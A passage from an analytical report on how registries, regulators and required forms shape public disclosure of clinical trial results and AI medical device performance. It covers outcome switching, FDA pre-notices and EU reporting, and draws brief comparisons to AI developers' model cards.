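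This looks like the selective non-disclosure that disclosure theory predicts, though differences between the trials explain some of the gap. The trials without a p-value were smaller, with a median of 156 patients against 270, and more of them compared two active treatments, both of which make a significant result less likely. Whatever their reasons, half of the sponsors followed the form rather than the statute, so a law's wording may matter less than which fields its form requires.

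Sponsors reported more when the registry had an optional field than when it had no field. *The quality of reporting general safety parameters and immune-related adverse events* compared registry entries with journal articles for trials of a group of cancer drugs. The registry had an optional field for the dictionary used to classify side effects, and every sponsor named one there, while only 29% of articles did. The registry had no field for the scale used to grade severity, and only 12% of its entries named the scale, while every article did.

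#### Fields that are full but vague

A sponsor can complete a mandatory field and still tell readers very little. If the main outcome is "improvement in depression", the sponsor could later choose among several questionnaires, dates and definitions of improvement. *The ClinicalTrials.gov results database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) found that 61% of a sample of 100 registered outcomes did not specify the measure precisely enough. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* counted an outcome as completely defined if the description included both the method and the timing of the measurement. Only 44% of main outcomes in registry entries met this standard, compared with 84% in journal articles. The free-text articles were more complete, perhaps because authors wrote them after the trial, when they knew exactly what they had measured.

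### Outcome switching

Registries exist partly to prevent outcome switching, in which researchers register one main outcome and report a different one. Suppose a drug has no effect, but a trial measures 14 independent outcomes, a typical number for a trial in a leading journal. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

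1 − 0.975¹⁴ ≈ 30%

A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective if researchers must stick to the main outcome they chose in advance, and a 30% chance if they can choose it after seeing the results. A developer that publishes only its best test result gains the same kind of advantage. In both cases, the advantage is smaller if the different results tend to rise and fall together.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs that registration had removed this advantage. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials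 before publication and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, some other cardiovascular outcome did show a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, nearly half of the later trials could have looked successful.

Registration is only one possible cause of this result. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around then. Routine heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few alternatives. Tougher comparison treatments, for example, are an unlikely explanation because the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed. But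 they accept that their study cannot show cause.

The paper's list of trials gives two more reasons to doubt that registration explains the decline. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened in 2000, so registration can't have influenced their original design, though it could have discouraged researchers from changing the main outcome at the end. The main outcome was also a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width in about half of the earlier trials, compared with four of the 25 later ones. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the share showing a benefit also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

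Outcome switching continued. A 2015 review of 27 studies, cited in *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), found a discrepancy in the main outcome in a median of 31% of trials. In half of the trials where researchers could tell whether the switch had affected statistical significance, it favoured a significant result. Later studies found similar rates: 26% in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018), 33% in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) and 27% in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), which covered journals on digestive and liver disease. These samples differ too much to show a trend, but they give no sign of a decline.

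The rates also leave out trials that nobody could check. In the 2018 study, a further 13% of trials had a registered outcome too vague to compare with the article. In the 2019 study, researchers had registered 16.5% of the trials only after completing them, when they could already have known the results.

### What happened when COMPare wrote to the journals

Goldacre and colleagues tested whether journals would correct the record when someone pointed out a discrepancy. Their COMPare team checked every trial published in five leading medical journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers, over six weeks in late 2015. The team compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if that was not public, the registry entry. Like CONSORT, it accepted any change that the article declared. When it found an undeclared change, it sent the journal a short letter for publication.

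| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter, and the journals published 23 of the letters (40%). *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print one. The *BMJ* posted its letters only as online comments, but it formally corrected one trial.

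COMPare counted discrepancies in every planned outcome, so the 87% is not the rate at which trials switched their main outcome. Most discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes, of which authors correctly reported only 55%. Authors also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. They correctly reported 76% of main outcomes, and 13 of the 67 trials left one out altogether. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter but had the best record on main outcomes, so its refusals probably concealed less than the table suggests.

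The editors' replies help explain why the discrepancies persist. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the COMPare researchers that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the article with the registration themselves. That comparison took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* replied that inaccuracies in registrations were more a matter for those who oversee the registries. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with their printing unplanned ones.

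Editors at *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date. The COVID-19 trials later supported the complaint about vagueness, but an old entry is useful because it records what the researchers planned before they saw any results. The registry's staff check whether an entry is clear and consistent, but they don't compare it with the journal article, and the journals did not reliably do so either. The mandatory field allowed anyone willing to spend a few hours checking to detect outcome switching, but nobody was assigned to do it.

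## What happens when a reporting duty is rarely enforced?

A registry form makes results comparable only if sponsors submit it. In 2007, Congress required sponsors to do so for many trials and let the FDA fine those that didn't, but the agency has rarely fined anyone. The US record is therefore rough evidence of what a legal duty achieves on its own and what enforcement adds.

### Reporting since 2008

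*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) identified 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law and ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors posted results within a year for only 13.4% of them. At the time, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The federal rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these disputes by tying coverage to specific registry fields.

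The first results required under the new rule were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 on time and 964 late, which left 1,523 with no results. The researchers gave sponsors the benefit of the doubt by leaving out any trial whose status was unclear and by counting results as reported while the registry's staff were still reviewing them.

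Later counts come from three sources. *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007*, a consultancy's conference poster by Long and Fox, used DeVito's data up to September 2022. The 2025 figure is from TrialsTracker, a public website that follows overdue trials. The FDA (2026) estimated in March that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results.

| Date of count | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
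|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13,327 | 13% | 38% |
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 41% | 64% |
| September 2022 | 13,914 | 41% | 73% |
| April 2025 | 25,691 | not given | 78% |
| March 2026 (FDA) | not given | not given | 70% |

The last column rises partly because sponsors of older trials have had longer to catch up. That extra time doesn't affect the on-time share, which barely moved between 2019 and 2022. The FDA's figure may cover different trials from the 2025 figure, so the apparent decline between them may not be real. The FDA can consult confidential files to decide whether the law applies to a trial. *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices.

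The increase in on-time reporting from 13% to 41% is evidence that a clear duty can work with little enforcement. Craven (2021) reports in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* that the FDA sent warning letters in 2013 and 2014 and then largely stopped until 2020, so few sponsors had much reason to fear a penalty when the new rule arrived. But some of the increase is probably an artefact. DeVito and colleagues point out that the earlier study unavoidably included trials the law did not cover, which would have made compliance look worse than it was.

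Sponsors complied best when they also wanted FDA approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that were subject to them. The registry could not accept results until 2008, so part of this difference comes from sponsors becoming able to post results, not from the duty to do so. But the FDA issued no public notices of noncompliance during the study period, so fear of one can't explain why sponsors posted results for all 41 trials.

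### Concealment or disorganisation?

FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in March 2026 that companies were too often "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post on a blog about FDA law, Wicks and Clissold (2026) accept that this may happen in a limited number of cases. In their experience, though, companies usually fail to report because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is.

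The counts on Long and Fox's poster allow a rough test, because companies have more to lose commercially from a bad result than universities do.

| Sponsor | Trials due by September 2022 | On time | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5,889 | 49% | 73% |
| Universities, individuals and community organisations | 7,441 | 36% | 73% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 405 | 45% | 97% |
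| Other US government | 179 | 21% | 52% |

Companies met the deadline much more often than universities did. This favours the lawyers' explanation, since large companies have departments that handle such paperwork. Experience seems to matter even more than the type of sponsor. In DeVito and colleagues' analysis, the odds of reporting were about 17 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest.

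Companies reported on time more often, but of the trials that missed the deadline, they had eventually reported 47%, compared with 58% for universities and similar sponsors. An organisation that is good at paperwork should have fewer accidental lapses, so a larger share of its missing results may be deliberate. Small companies also go out of business and leave nobody to report, which would produce the same pattern. Disorganisation probably explains most late reports, and concealment probably explains some of the results that are never reported.

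### Trials inside and outside the law

One possible way to isolate the effect of a reporting duty is to compare trials that the law covers with trials that it doesn't. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. They cite a reporting rate of 77% for trials under a mandate and 48% for a random sample of US trials, and suggest that mandates seem to increase reporting even when nobody imposes financial penalties. Neither figure comes from their own data, and both need correcting or explaining.

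The 77% figure comes from TrialsTracker. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers give it as 78% (20,039 of 25,691 trials) and describe it as the share reported within a year. That description is almost certainly a mistake, because the on-time rate in 2022 was only about 41%. The figure fits much better as the share reported at any time.

The 48% comes from *Comparison of Availability of Trial Results in ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed*, by Nelson, Tse and colleagues. They sampled 400 trials and found results for 245 in either the registry or a journal. Only 117 had results in the registry, which is 48% of those 245 but 29% of the whole sample. The 29% is the figure that corresponds to TrialsTracker's 78%.

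The corrected gap is therefore about 49 percentage points instead of 29, but it still doesn't measure the effect of the law. According to TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, Nelson and colleagues drew their sample of 400 from 9,102 trials with at least one US site, and the law must have covered some of these. They took 100 trials from each of four types of funder, so the result is not a US average, and the 100 funded by the NIH included trials subject to that agency's own reporting policy. They also looked for results in 2021, while the TrialsTracker figure is from 2025. Most importantly, the law applies mainly to later-stage trials of drugs and devices, and many of these are run by experienced companies that might well report more often even without the law.

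The California data allow a somewhat fairer comparison, between trials linked to the same seven universities and completed in the same four years. Only 92 of the 1,091 trials fell under the law, according to TrialsTracker. By January 2025, sponsors had reported results for 83 of these (90%), although 65 were late. Of the other 999 trials, between 42% and 50% had results in the registry, depending on how many of the 83 already had results there when the researchers collected their data. The covered trials were few, though, and probably still differed in kind from the others.

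The duty may also have increased reporting of trials it did not cover. At Stanford University, the share of trials with registry results within two years rose from 3% for those completed in 2007–2010 to 39% for those in 2014–2017, even though the law covered few of the later trials. If universities hired staff to meet the legal duty and those staff also posted results for other trials, comparing covered and uncovered trials would understate the law's effect.

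### Letters, notices and fines

The FDA has four steps available, each more serious than the last.

| Step | What it involves | Use so far | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A message asking for voluntary compliance | More than 2,200 recipients on 30 March 2026 | None published |
| Pre-notice | A letter about a specific trial, which the FDA will review again after 30 days | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 | More than 90% resolved, by counts in 2021 and 2023 |
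| Notice of noncompliance | A public finding that the sponsor broke the law, with 30 days to put it right | 8 from 2021 to April 2026, then 2 more | All of the first five resolved |
| Fine | More than $10,000 for each day of violation | None | None |

Wicks and Clissold report a total of 232 pre-notices and eight notices. In November 2026, Russo reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that the FDA had sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. In July 2026, the fines column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices was empty for all eight earlier recipients, and there is no sign that the agency has fined anyone since. Long and Fox calculated that the government could have imposed more than $45 billion in fines by March 2023.

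The pre-notice has the best record of the four. For *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain every pre-notice up to April 2021. Of the 57 sponsors that received one about missing results, more than 90% had reported by August 2021, and those that reported after the letter took a median of about three weeks. The first three sponsors to receive a public notice all reported within a month. In December 2023, FDA commissioner Robert Califf wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that the agency had sent over 100 pre-notices and that sponsors had resolved more than 90% of them.

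Some of these sponsors would have reported anyway. By Long and Fox's figures, sponsors had reported about 55% of the trials that missed the deadline by September 2022, nearly all without a formal letter. But that took up to several years, and a sponsor that has been silent for years is unlikely to report by coincidence three weeks after receiving a letter. The term "resolved" is also slightly generous, since the FDA has closed some cases because the company no longer existed.

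The threat had much less effect on sponsors that did not receive a letter. Long and Fox found that the on-time reporting rate was 40.7% before the FDA's first public notice in April 2021 and 42.3% afterwards. The difference is statistically significant, but other things changed over the same period, including the pandemic's disruption of research. The increase doesn't seem to have lasted, because the annual rate fell from 40.9% in 2021 to 37.5% in 2022.

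A notice to one sponsor gave others little reason to report. In April 2025, more than 5,600 covered trials had no reported results, so even if every pre-notice the FDA has sent had concerned one of these trials, the letters would have reached only about 4% of them. A sponsor that did receive a letter could still avoid a fine by reporting promptly, so in practice sponsors have risked a penalty only for ignoring the letters, not for reporting late.

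#### Why the FDA sends so few

In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year. The FDA (2024) agreed that pre-notices were very effective but refused to commit to a number. Its main practical reason was that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand before sending each one. A fine requires far more work, because the agency has to gather evidence and line up witnesses, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing before a judge, then appeal to a government board and finally to a federal court.

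These are good reasons not to fine thousands of sponsors, but weaker reasons for sending an average of fewer than 20 letters a year. The agency granted the group's request to publish the letters, and in December 2023 it put all past pre-notices on its website. But it declined to be stricter with sponsors that ignore a pre-notice, although the group's analysis suggests that this could help. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) looked at 32 cases and found that sponsors responded faster to a public notice than to a pre-notice. The sample is small, and the FDA sends notices only to sponsors that have already had one warning.

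The messages of March 2026 were a much larger effort, sent to companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or might not have passed the registry's quality review. Because these were reminders and not findings, the FDA could presumably send them without first settling each trial's legal status. It does not appear to have published how many recipients then reported. That is unfortunate, because this was the best chance so far to learn whether letters still prompt sponsors to report when thousands receive one at once.

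### Europe's new rule and its older letters

Since a new regulation took effect in 2022, the European Union has required sponsors to post trial results within a year. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials whose results fell due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had made no substantive results public for the other 98. The on-time rate, just under 50%, is somewhat better than the American one. But the first trials to finish under a new rule are likely to be short or to have stopped early, so the rate could change as results from longer trials fall due. Bruckner led the study and founded TranspariMED, which has long campaigned on the issue.

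The researchers found that sponsors had uploaded 47 supposed results documents that omitted data for at least one main outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases they could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. The European registry accepts results as PDF files, and Bruckner concludes that regulators never checked what was in them. In the US, ClinicalTrials.gov uses set fields and staff review, which make it much harder to submit such incomplete results. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) plans to require results in a structured numerical format but has not announced a date.

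EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), a letter sent on 2 July to health groups that had complained about missing results, describes how European regulators are responding. The registry now emails sponsors as well as showing alerts inside the system. Regulators can track late results by country, and by the end of 2026 their quarterly reports will include the number of trials with a summary of results. The letter also mentions a publicity campaign aimed at sponsors. It leaves any further measures to national governments, which supervise the trials and can impose penalties.

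National regulators had already shown under earlier rules that writing to sponsors can get trial results published. *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*, a report from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes how the EMA listed overdue trials and regulators in six countries contacted the sponsors. In Belgium, sponsors then uploaded results for 45% of the 577 trials on the list. Denmark's regulator pressed the sponsors of about 300 trials, and around 230 now have published results. The size of the fines is unlikely to have persuaded sponsors, because in most of the countries with a set penalty the maximum was €25,000 to €50,000, a small sum compared with the cost of a drug trial.

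Nobody randomly chose which sponsors to contact, and some would have reported without a letter. The countries that did little provide a useful but imperfect comparison. TranspariMED found little or no action in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and 12 of the 15 large European sponsors with very weak records were in France or Italy. The problem has continued in France. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, among French trials completed in 2021, 69% of those with private sponsors had registry results within three years, compared with only 21% of those with public sponsors.

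This evidence and the American pre-notices show that a letter about a named trial is the most effective cheap step regulators have tried. Clearer rules on who must report probably come second, and may have produced more reports in total because they applied to every sponsor. Making an example of a few offenders achieved little. The EMA's automatic emails cost even less than letters, but sponsors may find them easier to ignore, and there is no evidence yet on how many respond.

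### Where trials escape the duty

A sponsor can also leave results unpublished without breaking the law. The US duty does not cover the earliest stage of drug testing, small feasibility studies of devices, trials of behavioural treatments or studies that only observe patients. Sponsors of trials that ended before the 2017 rule took effect do not have to post results if the FDA never approved the product. This exempts the trials of many failed products, whose results are among the most likely to stay unpublished.

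A trial's location can also put it outside the US reporting law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials with overdue results in October 2020, only four of which fell under the US law. The number covered may be higher, because a US court ruled in February 2020 that the duty also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, and TrialsTracker did not yet reflect the ruling.

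Delays that the law allows also hold back results. DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials with certificates of delay, about one in seven of those that had passed the one-year mark. These delays can protect a company's legitimate commercial interests, but they may also make doctors wait longest for information on the newest treatments.

Exemptions weaken enforcement as well as coverage. The FDA has to examine confidential files before it sends a pre-notice because the law covers only some trials, and outsiders can't always tell which. The UK's research ethics regulator requires every trial to report results within a year, so anyone with a list of trials and their completion dates can work out which are overdue.

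AI regulators would have far fewer organisations to write to, so they could easily send a letter to every major developer. They would find it harder to know when a report was due. For example, a regulator could not have called the missing system card for GPT-4.1 overdue without its own definition of a frontier model and a list of the models that met it.

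## Does a regulator's review of medical devices make the public record comparable?

Trial sponsors enter their results in a form that anyone can read. Device makers instead write a confidential submission, which the FDA checks in detail, and a short public summary. If thorough private review is enough to create a good public record, these summaries should be among the best disclosures anywhere. Researchers have tested this on devices that contain AI, such as software that marks suspected tumours on a scan. More than 1,300 of these devices are on the US market, and their makers have to describe how well a model performs, much as AI developers do.

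### What the FDA receives

Nearly every 510(k) submission since October 2023 has had to use eSTAR, an interactive PDF form. In October 2025, the FDA extended the requirement to De Novo requests, which are for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. According to the FDA's *eSTAR Program*, the form uses the maker's earlier answers to show only the questions relevant to the device. A message at the top marks the form as incomplete until the maker has filled it in correctly, and the agency's online portal rejects incomplete forms.

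The FDA then screens the file and can put it on hold if an answer is inaccurate or if none of the attachments to a question are relevant. If the maker doesn't correct the submission within 180 days, the agency treats it as withdrawn. This check is needed because a wrong answer in a drop-down menu can make the form skip later questions. According to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, a lead reviewer next examines the substance and can ask for more information, which the maker has another 180 days to supply in full.

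The FDA expects the eSTAR form to make submissions more complete and reviews more efficient, but it gives no before-and-after figures. The available data on review times don't show whether the form has made reviews faster. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, found that 510(k) reviews took a median of 151 days. But many of those makers would have applied before the form became compulsory, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The best evidence for eSTAR is therefore its design, which prevents makers from submitting the form online with a required section empty.

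Two complete submissions may still not be comparable. Makers supply much of their evidence as attachments, such as Word documents, spreadsheets or videos, so the form specifies where the evidence goes more than how makers measure it. The legal test doesn't require a common measure either. A reviewer compares each new device with one older device, called the predicate, and doesn't have to rank the new device against the rest of the market.

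### What the public receives

After clearing a device, the FDA posts its decision letter, the approved uses and either a 510(k) summary or a 510(k) statement. A statement is only a promise to supply safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. Federal rules require a summary to identify the predicate (the existing device used for comparison), describe the new device and its intended use, compare the two devices' technology and briefly discuss any tests the maker relied on. For clinical tests, the maker should describe the people studied "where applicable", but the rules do not specify which characteristics to report or which performance measures to use.

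The eSTAR form can generate a summary from the maker's answers, but makers don't have to use this feature and can edit the result by hand. Makers also have a commercial reason to be brief, because a competitor can use a cleared device as a predicate. Among the AI devices cleared in 2024, the median age of predicates was only 2.2 years.

Two larger studies examined what the summaries of AI devices contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The table combines their results with those for 2024. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the device identifies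 as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the device identifies as not having it.

| Item | Share of devices for which it was public | Devices studied |
|---|---|---|
| The predicate | 97.5% | 159 (510(k) only, 2024) |
| Whether there was a clinical study | 80% | 903 |
| Study design | 53% | 691 |
| Sample size | 47% | 691 |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 29% | 168 (2024) |
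| Number of test sites | 18% | 691 |
| Any assessment of bias between groups of patients | 8.7% | 691 |
| Demographics of the people studied | 4.5% | 691 |

The predicate is the only item in the table that every summary must contain, and the only one that makers almost always gave. Required fields in the trial registry showed the same pattern. The comparison isn't perfect, because the whole application depends on the predicate and a maker is unlikely to forget it. But fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, even though it takes up no more space than the name of a device.

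Researchers can disagree about what a free-text summary contains. Lin and colleagues found a stated type of data collection for 305 of their 691 devices: retrospective (using existing records), prospective (following new patients) or both. Windecker and colleagues found only 246 devices with such a stated design, although their list was longer and should include almost all of the same devices. The most likely reason is that they recorded the design only for clinical performance studies, while Lin and colleagues also counted other tests. A field with defined options would have left researchers much less to interpret.

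### Did the 2021 guidance improve the summaries?

In 2021 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published ten principles of good machine learning practice, on subjects such as data quality, testing and fairness. Device makers did not have to follow them, so comparing summaries written before and after 2021 is a rough test of whether voluntary guidance changes what the summaries report.

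One research team scored 1,012 summaries of AI devices cleared or approved up to December 2024. The team's AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting score gives a device up to 17 points, one for each category of information about how the maker developed the model and how well it performs. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance figure.

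Scores rose by 0.88 points after the guidance (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gain is only about 5% of the scale. The average for the whole period was 3.3, so the later summaries must have averaged roughly between 3.3 and 4.2. By contrast, trial sponsors reported deaths far more often once the registry made the table of deaths compulsory.

The guidance may not have caused even the small gain, because the technology and the journals' expectations changed over the same years. It may also have been a weak test of how much guidance can improve disclosure, because its principles mainly concern how to develop a model well, and a maker could follow most of them without adding anything to its public summary.

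Lin and colleagues found that makers reported more on some subjects after 2021 and less on others. The share of devices with an assessment of bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, and the share with test data available online rose from 1.6% to 28.4%. But the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, found a similar mixture in more recent summaries. They searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords, then judged by hand whether each one contained real evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. The share of included summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles rose by only 2% a year, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

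These percentages make device makers' reporting look better than it was, because Salih and colleagues calculated them from 519 summaries after excluding 586 that contained no relevant evidence. The table adds the excluded summaries back to the total.

| Evidence in the summary | Share of the 519 included | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (for example, to noisy or missing data) | 57.6% | 27.1% |
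| Universality (testing at several sites or on outside data) | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability (records that allow an audit) | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| None of the six | 24.7% | 64.6% |

The study period also includes the date eSTAR became compulsory. If more complete submissions led to more complete public summaries, reporting should have improved in 2024 and 2025, but there was no clear overall gain. Salih and colleagues did not set out to test eSTAR, and some of their six principles may have no matching question in the form. Still, this is the closest available evidence to a direct test, and it gives no sign that tighter control of the private submissions improved the summaries.

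### What a missing fact means

All of these studies relied on public information, so they measure what outsiders can learn. A fact missing from a summary may still be in the confidential file, so a low score does not show that the maker skipped a test or that the FDA overlooked it. For example, 95.5% of devices have no published demographics, but the FDA could have seen demographics for anywhere from 4.5% to 100% of devices.

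The range is narrower for clinical studies because some makers state that they did not carry one out. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 505 had a reported clinical study, 218 had an explicit statement that there was none, and 180 had neither. The share with a study is therefore between 56%, if none of those 180 had one, and 76%, if all of them did. Requiring makers to state whether they carried out a study would remove this uncertainty without revealing any trade secret.

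Recalls offer a weak clue about the 180 silent cases. The counts in the same study imply the following rates:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices with no information on whether a study was done resemble those without a study much more than those with one, as would be expected if most of their makers had no study to report. But the numbers are small, and other differences between the devices could explain the pattern. Devices that include hardware had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software alone, and may also be less likely to need a clinical study. Older devices have had more time to be recalled.

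A stricter review may put more information on the public record. Lin and colleagues found public results from a safety assessment for 27% of devices cleared through the 510(k) route and for 11 of the 20 (55%) that came through De Novo, where the maker cannot rely on an older device to show that its own is safe. Twenty devices are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that the regulator's demands have some effect on what the public document includes.

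Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a trial. Twelve had results in the registry, 12 had a journal article, and three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. In radiology, which accounts for 78% of the devices, three of 1,059 had a registered trial. These figures cover public evidence, so they may not reflect all the testing that was done.

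The paper's title is stronger than its method supports. The researchers found trials through registry numbers on the FDA's 510(k) pages, so they could miss any trial whose number was not there. They also acknowledge that makers may have run internal studies without disclosing them. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study by August 2024, more than the 34 that the researchers linked to a trial over a year later. Lin and colleagues searched journals by device and company name and found related research for 272 of 691 devices (39%).

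The finding about patient outcomes is probably less open to these objections than the others, because the researchers also searched a database of medical articles for studies of patient outcomes. Lin and colleagues likewise found only three devices with reported patient outcomes, although they defined such outcomes more broadly. Many AI devices are tested on stored scans, and these tests can show whether the software finds a tumour but not whether patients live longer as a result. The reporting law for trials generally does not cover such studies, so the trial registry fills few of the gaps in the device summaries.

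### When the figures are there

Even a summary with performance figures may not help much in choosing between devices. Windecker and colleagues note that makers often reported sensitivity or specificity without clearly describing the patients the figure was based on.

Suppose a program finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. If 80% of the tumours in the test are large, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60, or 88%. If only 40% are large, it is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60, or 74%. The same program's sensitivity can therefore differ by 14 points depending on whose scans the maker used. A hospital comparing two products could mistake such a gap for a difference in quality.

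The number of people tested also varies, from 5 to 374,160 in the summaries that Lin and colleagues read, with a median of 300. The choice of measure can also make a weakness hard to see. Some makers report the area under the curve, which summarises how well a program separates sick from healthy patients across all possible cut-offs. Windecker and colleagues found devices that did well on this measure but had very low sensitivity or specificity at the cut-off the maker reported.

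### Europe's summary has required contents but covers few AI devices

The EU requires a public document with more clearly defined contents, called the summary of safety and clinical performance. Makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must describe the intended patients, the alternative treatments, the clinical evidence and the remaining risks. An independent certification body checks the summary itself before it goes into EUDAMED, the EU's device database. The American summary largely lacks a separate check of this kind. For some devices, the EU also requires the maker to write a version for patients.

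But most AI software falls into the middle risk classes and is exempt. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, a legal analysis from 2023, points out that EUDAMED publishes the main facts about safety and performance only for certain devices. The database is also years late. The European Commission set 28 May 2026 as the date from which companies had to use the first four of its six modules, including those for registering devices and certificates. The modules for clinical studies and incident reports are to follow, so even the devices it covers do not yet have a complete public record there.

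Where the summary isn't required, European disclosure looks as uneven as American disclosure. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, published in 2024, scored the public documents for 14 AI radiology products, all in the second-highest risk class. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Every maker described its software's inputs and outputs, but only half summarised the method, five said where the training data came from, and three said when it was collected. The four products with no scientific publications scored lowest, so the public record depended heavily on whether a maker chose to publish research. An earlier review, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found peer-reviewed evidence of performance for only 36 of 100 AI products on the European market.

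### The FDA's proposed model card

The FDA has proposed a more structured public account of AI devices. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what makers of these devices should include in a submission and how they should manage the software over its lifetime. The draft proposes a model card, much like those AI developers publish, and shows how a maker could include one in its 510(k) summary.

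The guidance has moved slowly. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed. Michelle Tarver, the head of its device centre, said in April that a final version was planned, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October, when the agency made it a top priority for the following twelve months.

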